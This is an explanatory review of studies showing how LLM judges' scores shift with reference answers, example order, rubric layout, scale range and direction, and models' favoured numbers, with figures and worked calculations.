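The judges' scores tended to agree more closely with human scores when the reference answer had a higher mark. Most references improved agreement for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small-24B compared with no reference, but only those marked 4 or 5 helped the two Qwen models. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that any reference included in a prompt be a full-mark answer.

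The design doesn't show whether the judges were responding to the reference's mark or its text, because the two changed together. A reference marked 2 was also a poor answer. A further test could keep the text fixed and change only the mark. If the scores moved with the mark, the number would be acting as an anchor, and if they did not, the judge would be comparing the answers themselves.

### What a reference tells the judge

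Unlike a random prior score, a reference answer can supply facts that the judge lacks and indicate how strictly to apply the rubric. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of providing a reference solution for grading a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked each paper out of 35, and their average mark served as the standard. Gemini Flash-Lite marked papers 1.78 points too low on average with the solution and 3.30 points too high without it. Its typical error was about 0.8 points larger without the solution. The solution evidently made the model stricter, perhaps because it revealed omissions that the model would otherwise have missed.

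Greater strictness can also make scores less accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, given the same solution, marked the papers 7.35 points too low. Removing the solution cut its average absolute error from 7.49 to 4.37. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that the model relied too heavily on the solution, and programming tasks usually have several correct answers. On a second exam, from a machine learning course, removing the solution hardly changed the model's error, so the effect of providing a solution depends on the exam, even for a single judge.

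Judges also weigh a reference against their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answer to a factual question with a wrong one and instructed judges to grade by it. The judges' reliability dropped sharply because they fell back on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. This is a failure if the judge is meant to follow an answer key strictly. It is also evidence that judges treat a reference as a claim that may be true or false, which is very different from how GPT-4.1 responded to a random prior score.

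The judge's instructions for using a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found only modest gains when judges comparing two answers were given a reference but little guidance on how to use it. Its own prompts name the task explicitly and ask which answer is closer to the reference.

### The mix and order of scored examples

In a few-shot prompt, which contains several scored examples, the share of examples with each score and which example comes last also influence the judge's scores. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) tested every sequence of one, two or three example essays of high, medium or low quality. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 scored 72 essays by learners of English, with three different sets of example essays for each sequence.

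The last example had more influence on the scores than the mix did. Yoshida's regression coefficients apply to standardised variables and to scores divided by 5, but they convert easily to points. A variable that equals 1 in a third of the prompts has a standard deviation of 0.471. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficients were 0.0150 for a high last example and −0.0207 for a low one. With the same mix of examples, ending on the high one instead of the low one therefore raised the score by

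5 × (0.0150 + 0.0207) / 0.471 ≈ 0.38 points

on the five-point scale. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same calculation gives 0.06 points.

The last example's pull improved the scores when it countered the judge's initial bias. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 overrated the essays, and prompts that ended with a low example brought it closer to the expert ratings. The November 2023 version underrated them, and ending with a high example helped.

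The mix of accepted and rejected examples can matter a great deal when the judge has only two verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* used Llama-3.1-8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The judge saw four examples with verdicts, then assessed 200 answers from each of two benchmarks. The answers stayed the same while the examples changed. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted, with two figures where two sets of examples had the same mix.

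| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected | 55.5 and 55.0 | 61.5 and 66.0 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

With mostly accepted examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on NExT-QA and wrongly rejected seven, so its scores were less accurate as well as different. The paper's explanation is that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepted examples add to the lean while rejected ones must first cancel it. The results with balanced prompts give this little support, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of the four cases. The experiment also used only one set of mostly accepted examples, and its mix of question types differed from that of the other sets. The jump is too large to dismiss, but its cause remains uncertain.

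Developers are likely to run into this problem because they often choose good answers as examples. Examples can also carry over the standards of whoever scored them. Habibullah and colleagues gave Gemini Flash-Lite two worked examples per question, with marks and reasons from a stronger Gemini model. Flash-Lite's scores went from an average of 1.78 points too low to 1.09 points too high.

Lail and Markham tested a single scored example with a more recent judge, GPT-5.4, on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The judge scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and its result counted as correct only if the right answer alone had the highest score. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from an unrelated category did as well as a good one from the same category, which suggests that the judge learned something general about the scale.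 The gains are small given the margin of error of about two points, and they disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer (81.5% without an example, 81.7% with a bad one).

GPT-5.4 may still be subject to anchoring despite this result. All four answers to a prompt shared the same kind of example, so an equal shift in their scores would leave the accuracy unchanged.

### The order of the rubric

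Reordering the rubric gives the judge no new information, so a judge that read it perfectly would give the same scores. The table shows how the changes in Li and colleagues' experiment affected the rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench.

| Judge | Baseline | Descending order | Random order | Letters as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 |
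| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 |

Descending order helped all five judges here, but on FLASK it helped only three. Li and colleagues advise against random order, although it improved GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores on both benchmarks. Most differences are a few hundredths or less. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, was the least stable. Random order lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on Vicuna Bench from 0.664 to 0.514.

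Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, suggested that rubric order matters because a judge treats the rubric as a multiple-choice question and prefers options in certain positions. This preference is hard to observe directly, because a judge that often picks the fourth line may favor that position or may rate most answers a 4. To separate the two, they had every answer scored under ten orderings of the rubric, with each score appearing exactly twice in each position. A judge that always gave a 4 would then pick every position 20% of the time, so any departure from 20% must come from position.

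On a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last (27.8% versus 16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. Since the direction of the bias differs between models, no single order suits every judge, which fits Li and colleagues' mixed results.

Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues estimated the strength of the position preference at 0.377 with the standard prompt and 0.373 with the instruction. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 0.249. Scored examples can themselves bias a judge, but they can also make it less dependent on the layout of the rubric, presumably because they give the judge something concrete to compare the answer with.

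Averaging over different orderings removes the position preference by construction. It significantly improved the correlation with human scores in eight of 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, mostly for judges with a strong preference. It also changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, compared with a fixed order. Position bias can't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B had very little of it and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Scores from one fixed order are nearly always whole numbers, so several answers may tie for first until averaging separates them.

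When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, their order affects the scores. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when engagement came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. Across judges and criteria, position had a statistically reliable effect in 58 of 60 tests. Stureborg and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's coherence scores were less accurate when they came later in the reply, and these results show that position can also raise or lower the scores.

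### Letters and Roman numerals

Changing the score labels can change how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, even when the labels mean the same thing, as "IV" and "4" do. With Roman numerals, GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.569 to 0.575, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.542 to 0.514 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.509 to 0.480. Letters slightly helped DeepSeek-V3 on both benchmarks with human scores and hurt Qwen3-8B on both. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional but orderly formats with strong judges. However, GPT-4o's gain from Roman numerals was below 0.001 on FLASK, and even its gain on BiGGen Bench is too small to justify that as a general rule.

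*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the score format shifted the overall level of the ratings, but each model still ranked the texts in much the same order. A developer who only ranks texts could ignore such a shift, but one who accepts every answer above 4.0 would have to reset the threshold.

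## Changing the range, width and direction of the scale

A scale from 0 to 4 and a scale from 3 to 7 both have five points, and adding 3 to a score on the first converts it to the second. If a judge decided how good an answer was before choosing the matching number, a developer could use either scale. Apart from rounding, it also wouldn't matter how many points the scale had or whether the best score was the highest number or the lowest. Researchers have tested all of these cases by changing the scale and keeping the answers the same.

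### Five points in four ranges

In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had Llama and Qwen models score the coherence of news summaries on scales of 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. The prompt was the G-Eval template with new end points and no description of the scores in between. The summaries came from SummEval, a benchmark of 100 news articles, each with 16 human-rated summaries. Fujinuma used ten articles for tuning and the other 90 for testing.

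The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings. This measure uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that simply added 1 to every score would have the same correlation in every column.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

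The 95% intervals extend at most about 0.06 on either side, so the choice of summaries can't explain Llama's drop from 0.426 to 0.257. No range suits every judge, since Llama did best on 3–7 but Qwen2.5-14B did much worse there than on 1–5, whether they were scoring coherence or relevance.

Part of the cause is that the judges favoured certain numbers. On the 2–6 scale, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave a large share of the summaries a 4, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured 2. A judge that gives most summaries the same score can't rank them, which lowers the correlation. Llama's bias may be towards the number 4 or towards the middle of the scale, since 4 is the midpoint of 2–6. Qwen2.5-7B's bias seems to be towards the number itself. It also gave 2 the highest probability on the 0–4 scale, where 2 is the midpoint, and it still favoured 2 on the 2–6 scale, where 2 is the worst possible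 score. Even so, its correlation on 2–6 was close to its best, so a favoured number doesn't always ruin the ranking.

Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen model, also seemed to favour 2 on the 2–6 scale. This is poor evidence that it favours that number, because 97.6% of its replies contained no usable score and Fujinuma's code replaced those replies with the lowest score, 2. The model's internal preference for 2 on the 0–4 scale is better evidence, since the lowest score there was 0.

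The effect was also much weaker on BiGGen Bench, where Llama-3.1-8B's correlations ranged from 0.336 to 0.361 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.489 to 0.517. BiGGen Bench describes every score for each question. If the judges' prompts included these descriptions, the numbers themselves may have had less influence on the ratings.

### Subtracting a smaller model's preferences

Fujinuma tried to remove the bias with contrastive decoding, which uses a second, usually smaller model from the same family as an assistant. For each possible score, the method computes

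log p(main) − λ log p(assistant)

and selects the score with the highest result. Here p is the probability each model gives to that score, and λ sets how strongly the assistant's preferences count against it.

Suppose the main model scores two summaries, one good and one weaker. It assigns the good summary a probability of 0.5 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, and the weaker one 0.7 and 0.1, so 4 is the most likely score for both. The assistant model assigns both summaries 0.64 for a 4 and 0.16 for a 5. With λ at 0.5, the subtraction amounts to dividing each of the main model's probabilities by the square root of the assistant's. For the good summary, this gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63 for a 4 and 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.00 for a 5, so its score rises to 5. For the weaker summary, the results are 0.88 and 0.25, so its score remains 4.

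Averaged over the four ranges, the correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B with a 3B assistant. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.344 to 0.375 with a 1B assistant, but only to 0.349 with a 3B assistant.

The Llama result with the 1B assistant is the best evidence that related models share a bias. On the 1–5 and 2–6 scales, the assistant's own scores had a correlation of 0.000 with the human ratings, so they seem to have contained no useful information about the summaries. Subtracting the assistant's preferences still raised the main model's correlation from 0.309 to 0.390 on 1–5 and from 0.257 to 0.337 on 2–6. This must have worked because the assistant favours certain numbers, a bias the larger model apparently shares. If so, averaging the scores of several judges from one family won't remove the bias. However, Fujinuma did not test an assistant from another family or a fixed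 penalty on the favoured number, and either might have worked just as well.

The method also removes good judgement that the two models share. When Fujinuma replaced the 3B assistant with Qwen2.5-7B, the 14B model's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with an assistant on 0–4 and 3–7, the ranges where it had done best alone. Fujinuma also had to tune λ for each range using human ratings, which a developer may not have.

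Changing the range changed how the judges ranked the summaries. This is the important result for a reward, because rescaling the scores afterwards can't restore a lost ranking. But Fujinuma recorded only the most likely score in the basic test, and a probability-weighted score might have distinguished summaries that all received a 4, as in the example above. Fujinuma also didn't test any judge larger than 14 billion parameters or train a policy.

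### Favoured numbers just below the maximum

Doyun Kim, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 ranges, mainly with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They rescaled every score to 0–100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Of the rescaled scores, 14.2% differed by more than ten points from those given on a 0–5 scale. This share averaged 19.9% for tasks without a clear right answer, compared with 11.8% for mathematics, science and code.

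In a follow-up test, a scale of 6.2–7.2 changed scores the most. GPT-5-mini gave 7.0, which rescales to 80, in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, it had given the maximum in 78.9% of cases. Many answers that would have scored 100 therefore scored 80, because 7.0 is a rounder number than 7.2. When the scale was 6–7, only 16.0% of scores differed by more than ten points from those on a 0–100 scale, compared with 81.5% for 6.2–7.2. A scale of 1.3–2.04 changed scores little despite its odd end points, because the judge often gave 2.0, which rescales to about 95.

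Doyun Kim and colleagues then told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of mathematics problems, 64.8% of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale had differed from the 0–5 scores by more than ten points, and the instruction cut this share to 3.2%. On the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard, it cut the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A judge can establish that a proof or calculation is fully correct, but it may always find something to improve in a piece of advice.

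Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to changes in the scale. When it changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's scores moved by more than ten points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus. These figures do not measure whether the ranking of the answers changed, which was Fujinuma's concern. If every score fell by 20 points, the change would cancel out in GRPO, but not against a fixed pass mark.

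### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

In principle, wider scales let a judge make finer distinctions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales, with about a week or more between sessions. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral-7B, rated the same items. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could divide it.

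The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the item's quality, the rater's general severity and a residual for everything else. For a single rater, the ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

An ICC of 1 means that, for each item, all raters gave the same score. The formula for the average of k raters divides the last two variances by k, so the average of a large panel can be reliable even if the individual raters are not.

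Rank correlation ignores everything except order. In this invented example, two judges rank three answers exactly as people do:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Rank correlation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 5 | | |
| Harsh judge | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Cautious judge | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The harsh judge loses some agreement because it always scores one point too low. The cautious judge has the right average but compresses the differences, which lowers the ICC more. This makes the ICC a good test of whether a judge's numbers can replace human ones, but it is stricter than some training methods need. For example, if the three answers formed a GRPO group, all three rows would give the same advantages.

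To compare people with models, Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged the twelve human ratings of each item, averaged the six model ratings, and calculated the ICC between the two averages. The last column of the table gives the average gap between them as a share of the scale.

| Scale | ICC within human panel | ICC within model panel | ICC between people and models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
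| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, which developers also use for training rewards. Agreement within the model panel, however, was highest on 0–10.

The best scale varied between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
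|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–10 scale came last on five benchmarks but first on MT-Bench, and 0–100 was best for comparing sentences. Each figure is based on only 25 items, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The judge mattered more than the scale. On 0–5, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Mistral-7B did best on 0–100, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst on it.

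The human ratings also changed with the scale, so it is hard to attribute the poor result on 0–10 to the judges. The six men in the panel agreed with one another less on 0–10 (ICC 0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.932 and 0.933). The men's agreement with the models also fell further, from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell from 0.831 to 0.805. Much of the weakness of 0–10 may therefore reflect how the six male students used it.

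### What a pooled figure leaves out

The model panel's ICC was 0.944 on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. People remained consistent on both, with ICCs of 0.899 and 0.930. Li, Zhao and colleagues call this pattern a "reliability illusion". Item variance is in the numerator of the ICC, so mixing very different items raises the ICC. Two judges will agree that a slur is more toxic than a greeting, and such cases can hide their disagreement about which of two decent summaries is better.

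The answers in a training group are often similar in quality, so a reward has to make the harder distinction between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing the best of several answers, where an overall correlation mixes agreement about which prompts have better answers with agreement about which answer to a given prompt is better, and only the second helps a developer choose. The study of 150 items can't show which scale would best rank answers within a group, because its items were not groups of competing answers.

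The researchers also checked whether each model's own scores matched across the three scales after rescaling. On ToxiGen, the average ICC between scales was 0.949. On MT-Bench, where answers are open-ended, the average was 0.740, and Mistral-7B's was only 0.479. Some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with the scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and nobody checked how closely a second run on the same scale would have matched the first.

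### Finer steps and negative numbers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, collected human ratings only once, on a scale of 1–7, so that these would stay fixed. Ten recent reasoning models then rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each on scales of 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1 and 0–100. After conversion to 1–7, a judge's average bias was only 0.11 points, although changing the scale alone could shift it by up to 0.93 points.

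In this study the finer scales did slightly better, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points on 0–1 and 0–100 and 0.55 on the other two. Rounding may explain part of the gap. The human standard averaged 10 or 15 ratings, so it was usually a fraction, which a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match exactly. The raters in the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues could use fractions on every scale, so a wide scale didn't have this advantage. The two results may be compatible, and neither is evidence that one width is always best.

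Rounding can't explain all the differences between scales. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature of the scale at a time and rescaled the scores to 0–1. Switching between whole numbers and fractions moved scores by an average of 0.146 on three-point scales, where rounding can account for up to 0.25. On 21-point scales, rounding can account for at most 0.025, but scores still moved by 0.078. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference. Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs, because the measure doesn't correct for it.

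Negative numbers can also change what a scale means. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and others, in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 10. A low number suggested the opposite of the quality being rated on the −5 to 5 scale, but only its absence on the 0 to 10 scale.

Models made a similar distinction when rating toxicity, which has no natural opposite. They seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" on scales with negative numbers, where 0 is the midpoint. If a judge gives a harmless comment a 0 on a scale of −3 to 3, converting the score to a 1–7 scale makes it a 4, halfway to extreme toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges using this scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The error affects harmless texts more than toxic ones, since a 3 still converts to a 7, so it also narrows the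 gap between them.

### When 1 is the best score

Reversing the numbers tests more directly whether they act as labels. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues (2026) took rubrics in which 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor, and swapped the numbers so that 1 meant excellent. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Seven judges scored answers from five benchmarks with both versions.

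To compare scores from the normal and reversed rubrics, the researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6. Suppose a judge considers a summary good and gives it a 4 with the normal rubric. The matching score with the reversed rubric is 2, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge instead gives a 4 again, the converted score is 6 − 4 = 2, which means poor on the normal rubric. For MT-Bench, which uses a scale of 1–10, the researchers subtracted from 11.

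The reversal test cannot detect a judge that gives every answer a 3 on a five-point scale. Reversing the scale turns a score of x into 6 − x, so 3 stays 3, and the judge's scores would be perfectly consistent even if it ignored the rubric. A ten-point scale has no whole-number score that stays the same when reversed.

### Repeatability as a baseline

Judges may also change their scores when nothing in the prompt has changed. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had judges score the same material three times and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On MT-Bench, the alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, far below the usual standard of 0.8. If a judge this unstable disagrees with itself after the scale is reversed, the reversal may not be the cause.

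Chanwoo Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal rubric twice, at a temperature of 0, and used the share of identical scores as a baseline. The effect of the reversal is the extra disagreement:

reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

The table shows four of the judges on SummEval. The researchers calculated the effects before rounding.

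| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Reversal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B about four times as much as GPT-5.4, after subtracting the share of scores each model changed when it repeated the task. Gemma changed 2.3% of its scores on repetition and 19.2% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 changed 13.8% on repetition and 18.1% after the reversal, so most of its disagreement was ordinary instability. Without the repetition baseline, the two models look almost equally robust, since both kept their score after the reversal in just over 80% of cases.

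Of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, 30 had a reversal effect above 0.02, a margin the researchers chose to allow for normal variation between runs. In 25 of those, the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. The largest effect was 0.333, for Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, and the smallest was zero, for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are correct. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were most sensitive to the reversal when scoring coherence or relevance and least sensitive when scoring consistency, which they can check against the article. Doyun Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks with and without a clear right answer.

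Agreement between two normal runs might be an unfair baseline, because scales on which 1 is best are less common and judges may use them less consistently. The researchers therefore also ran the reversed rubric twice for GPT-4o-mini on SummEval. The judge was slightly less consistent with the reversed rubric, as the two reversed runs agreed in 86.62% of cases and the two normal runs in 90.23%. But normal and reversed runs agreed with each other in only 65.04% of cases. Using the average of the two baselines reduced the estimated effect of reversing the scale only from 25.19 to 23.39 percentage points.

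High repeatability does not make a judge accurate, either. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores, while the judges' general severity hardly changed with temperature. A developer can make a judge more repeatable by lowering the temperature or averaging more runs, but the more consistent score may still be wrong.

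The reversal test can't show which of two conflicting scores is right, and it counts a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. But it compares scores for individual answers, which are what matter for a reward. When the researchers ranked whole systems by their average scores, the order often stayed the same when the scale was reversed. A developer who saw an unchanged leaderboard could therefore miss thousands of changes in the rewards for individual answers.

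### Averaging the two directions

Averaging the normal score with the converted reversed score might cancel the bias. Consider an invented judge that is drawn to the number 4, so that every score it gives is one point closer to 4 than it should be:

| Correct score | Normal score | Reversed score | Reversed score, converted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
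| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The normal scores don't distinguish the best answer from the middling one. Averaging the scores from both directions restores the order, because the pull towards 4 raises the middling answer in one direction and lowers it in the other. But the best and worst answers end up two points apart instead of four. The bias cancels completely only when the two errors are equal and opposite, which reversing the scale doesn't guarantee.

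With real judges, averaging usually helped a little. It brought scores closer to human ratings than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 judge-benchmark combinations on SummEval and BiGGen Bench. For example, Gemma-4-31B's rank correlation on SummEval rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three benchmarks that test whether the better of two answers gets the higher score, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, although the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in only nine.

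But averaging a normal run and a reversed run also uses two scores instead of one, which reduces noise and breaks ties whatever the direction of the scale. For a fairer test, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues compared this average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open models on all five benchmarks. Mixing the directions did not reliably beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

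The results for Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench show why both comparisons are necessary. Mixing the directions was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than using two normal runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than using two reversed runs, a difference well within the margin of error. The reversed rubric alone was therefore about 2.65 points more accurate than the normal one. Nearly all the benefit here came from making 1 the best score rather than from combining the two directions, which a comparison with normal runs alone would not have shown.

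## Numbers that models favour before they read the answer

Judges give some scores far more often than others. GPT-4 often gave a 3 on G-Eval's scale of 1 to 5, and Fujinuma's Llama judges gave many 4s on a scale of 2 to 6. A judge might do this because of something in the answers or the rubric, or because the model favours certain numbers in any task. If the model favours certain numbers in any task, a developer could measure that preference without showing it any answers, and then correct the scores. The simplest way to measure the preference is to ask the model for a random number.

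### The probability of every integer

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random integer between 1 and N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Earlier researchers had put such requests to a model many times and counted the replies. Ansari instead computed the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities, which removes sampling error:

P(n) = P(n without a leading space) × P(stop) + P(n with a leading space) × P(stop)

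Many models treat "17" and " 17" as different tokens, so the calculation includes both. P(stop) is the probability that the model ends its reply right after the number. Without it, the probability of answering 1 would include replies that begin with a 1 and continue, such as 17. Ansari then divided each P(n) by the total for all integers in the range, so the probabilities add up to 1.

To measure how far the result is from an even spread, Ansari used the total variation distance:

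TV = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/N| + |p₂ − 1/N| + … + |p_N − 1/N|)

The distance from an even spread is the share of the probability that would have to move to make all the integers equally likely. If a model chooses between 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the distance is ½ × (0.133 + 0.133 + 0.267) = 0.267. With 30 integers, the distance ranges from 0 for an even spread to 0.967 for a model that always picks the same number.

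Ansari compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. In all 15 pairs where both versions gave usable replies, the tuned model's answers were less evenly spread. The table shows five of the pairs for N = 30.

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
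| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The favourite number varies between models. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in the other five. After tuning, gemma-3-4b picked 17 with a probability of 0.9996. SmolLM2-1.7B changed the least.

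The tuned models did share some biases. They almost never picked 1 or N, which the base models picked 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between. They also avoided multiples of 10. For N = 100, a typical base model gave the multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 0.92 times their proportional share of the probability, while a typical tuned model gave them almost none.

Two of Ansari's ranges, 1–5 and 1–10, are common judging scales. In 30 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, the model chose 3 most often from 1–5, and in 28 it chose 7 most often from 1–10. G-Eval's most frequent score is also 3. But a judge with these habits would almost never give a 1 or a 5, whereas many judges often give the top score.

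### The stage of training that narrows the choice

Ansari tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, but larger models don't seem to choose numbers more evenly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, sampled numbers from 0 to 10 from several versions of Llama-3.1. The numbers from the 70-billion-parameter versions were less evenly spread than those from the 8-billion-parameter versions. The base models slightly favoured 7, and the tuned versions favoured it much more.

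Another weakness of Ansari's comparison is that the prompts differed. The base models saw two examples and continued the pattern, while the tuned models received a chat message. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added different amounts of the result to the base model. They then asked for choices with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the total variation distance between the requested probabilities and the model's. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the weight difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it.

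Training in general doesn't have this effect. After trillions of tokens of further training on text without instructions, Qwen2.5-Coder had a distance of 0.168. The base model had 0.203 in the same comparison, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after training on example replies, to 0.411 after training on preferences and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

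When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. A developer who tells a judge to give fewer 4s might similarly find that it overuses another score.

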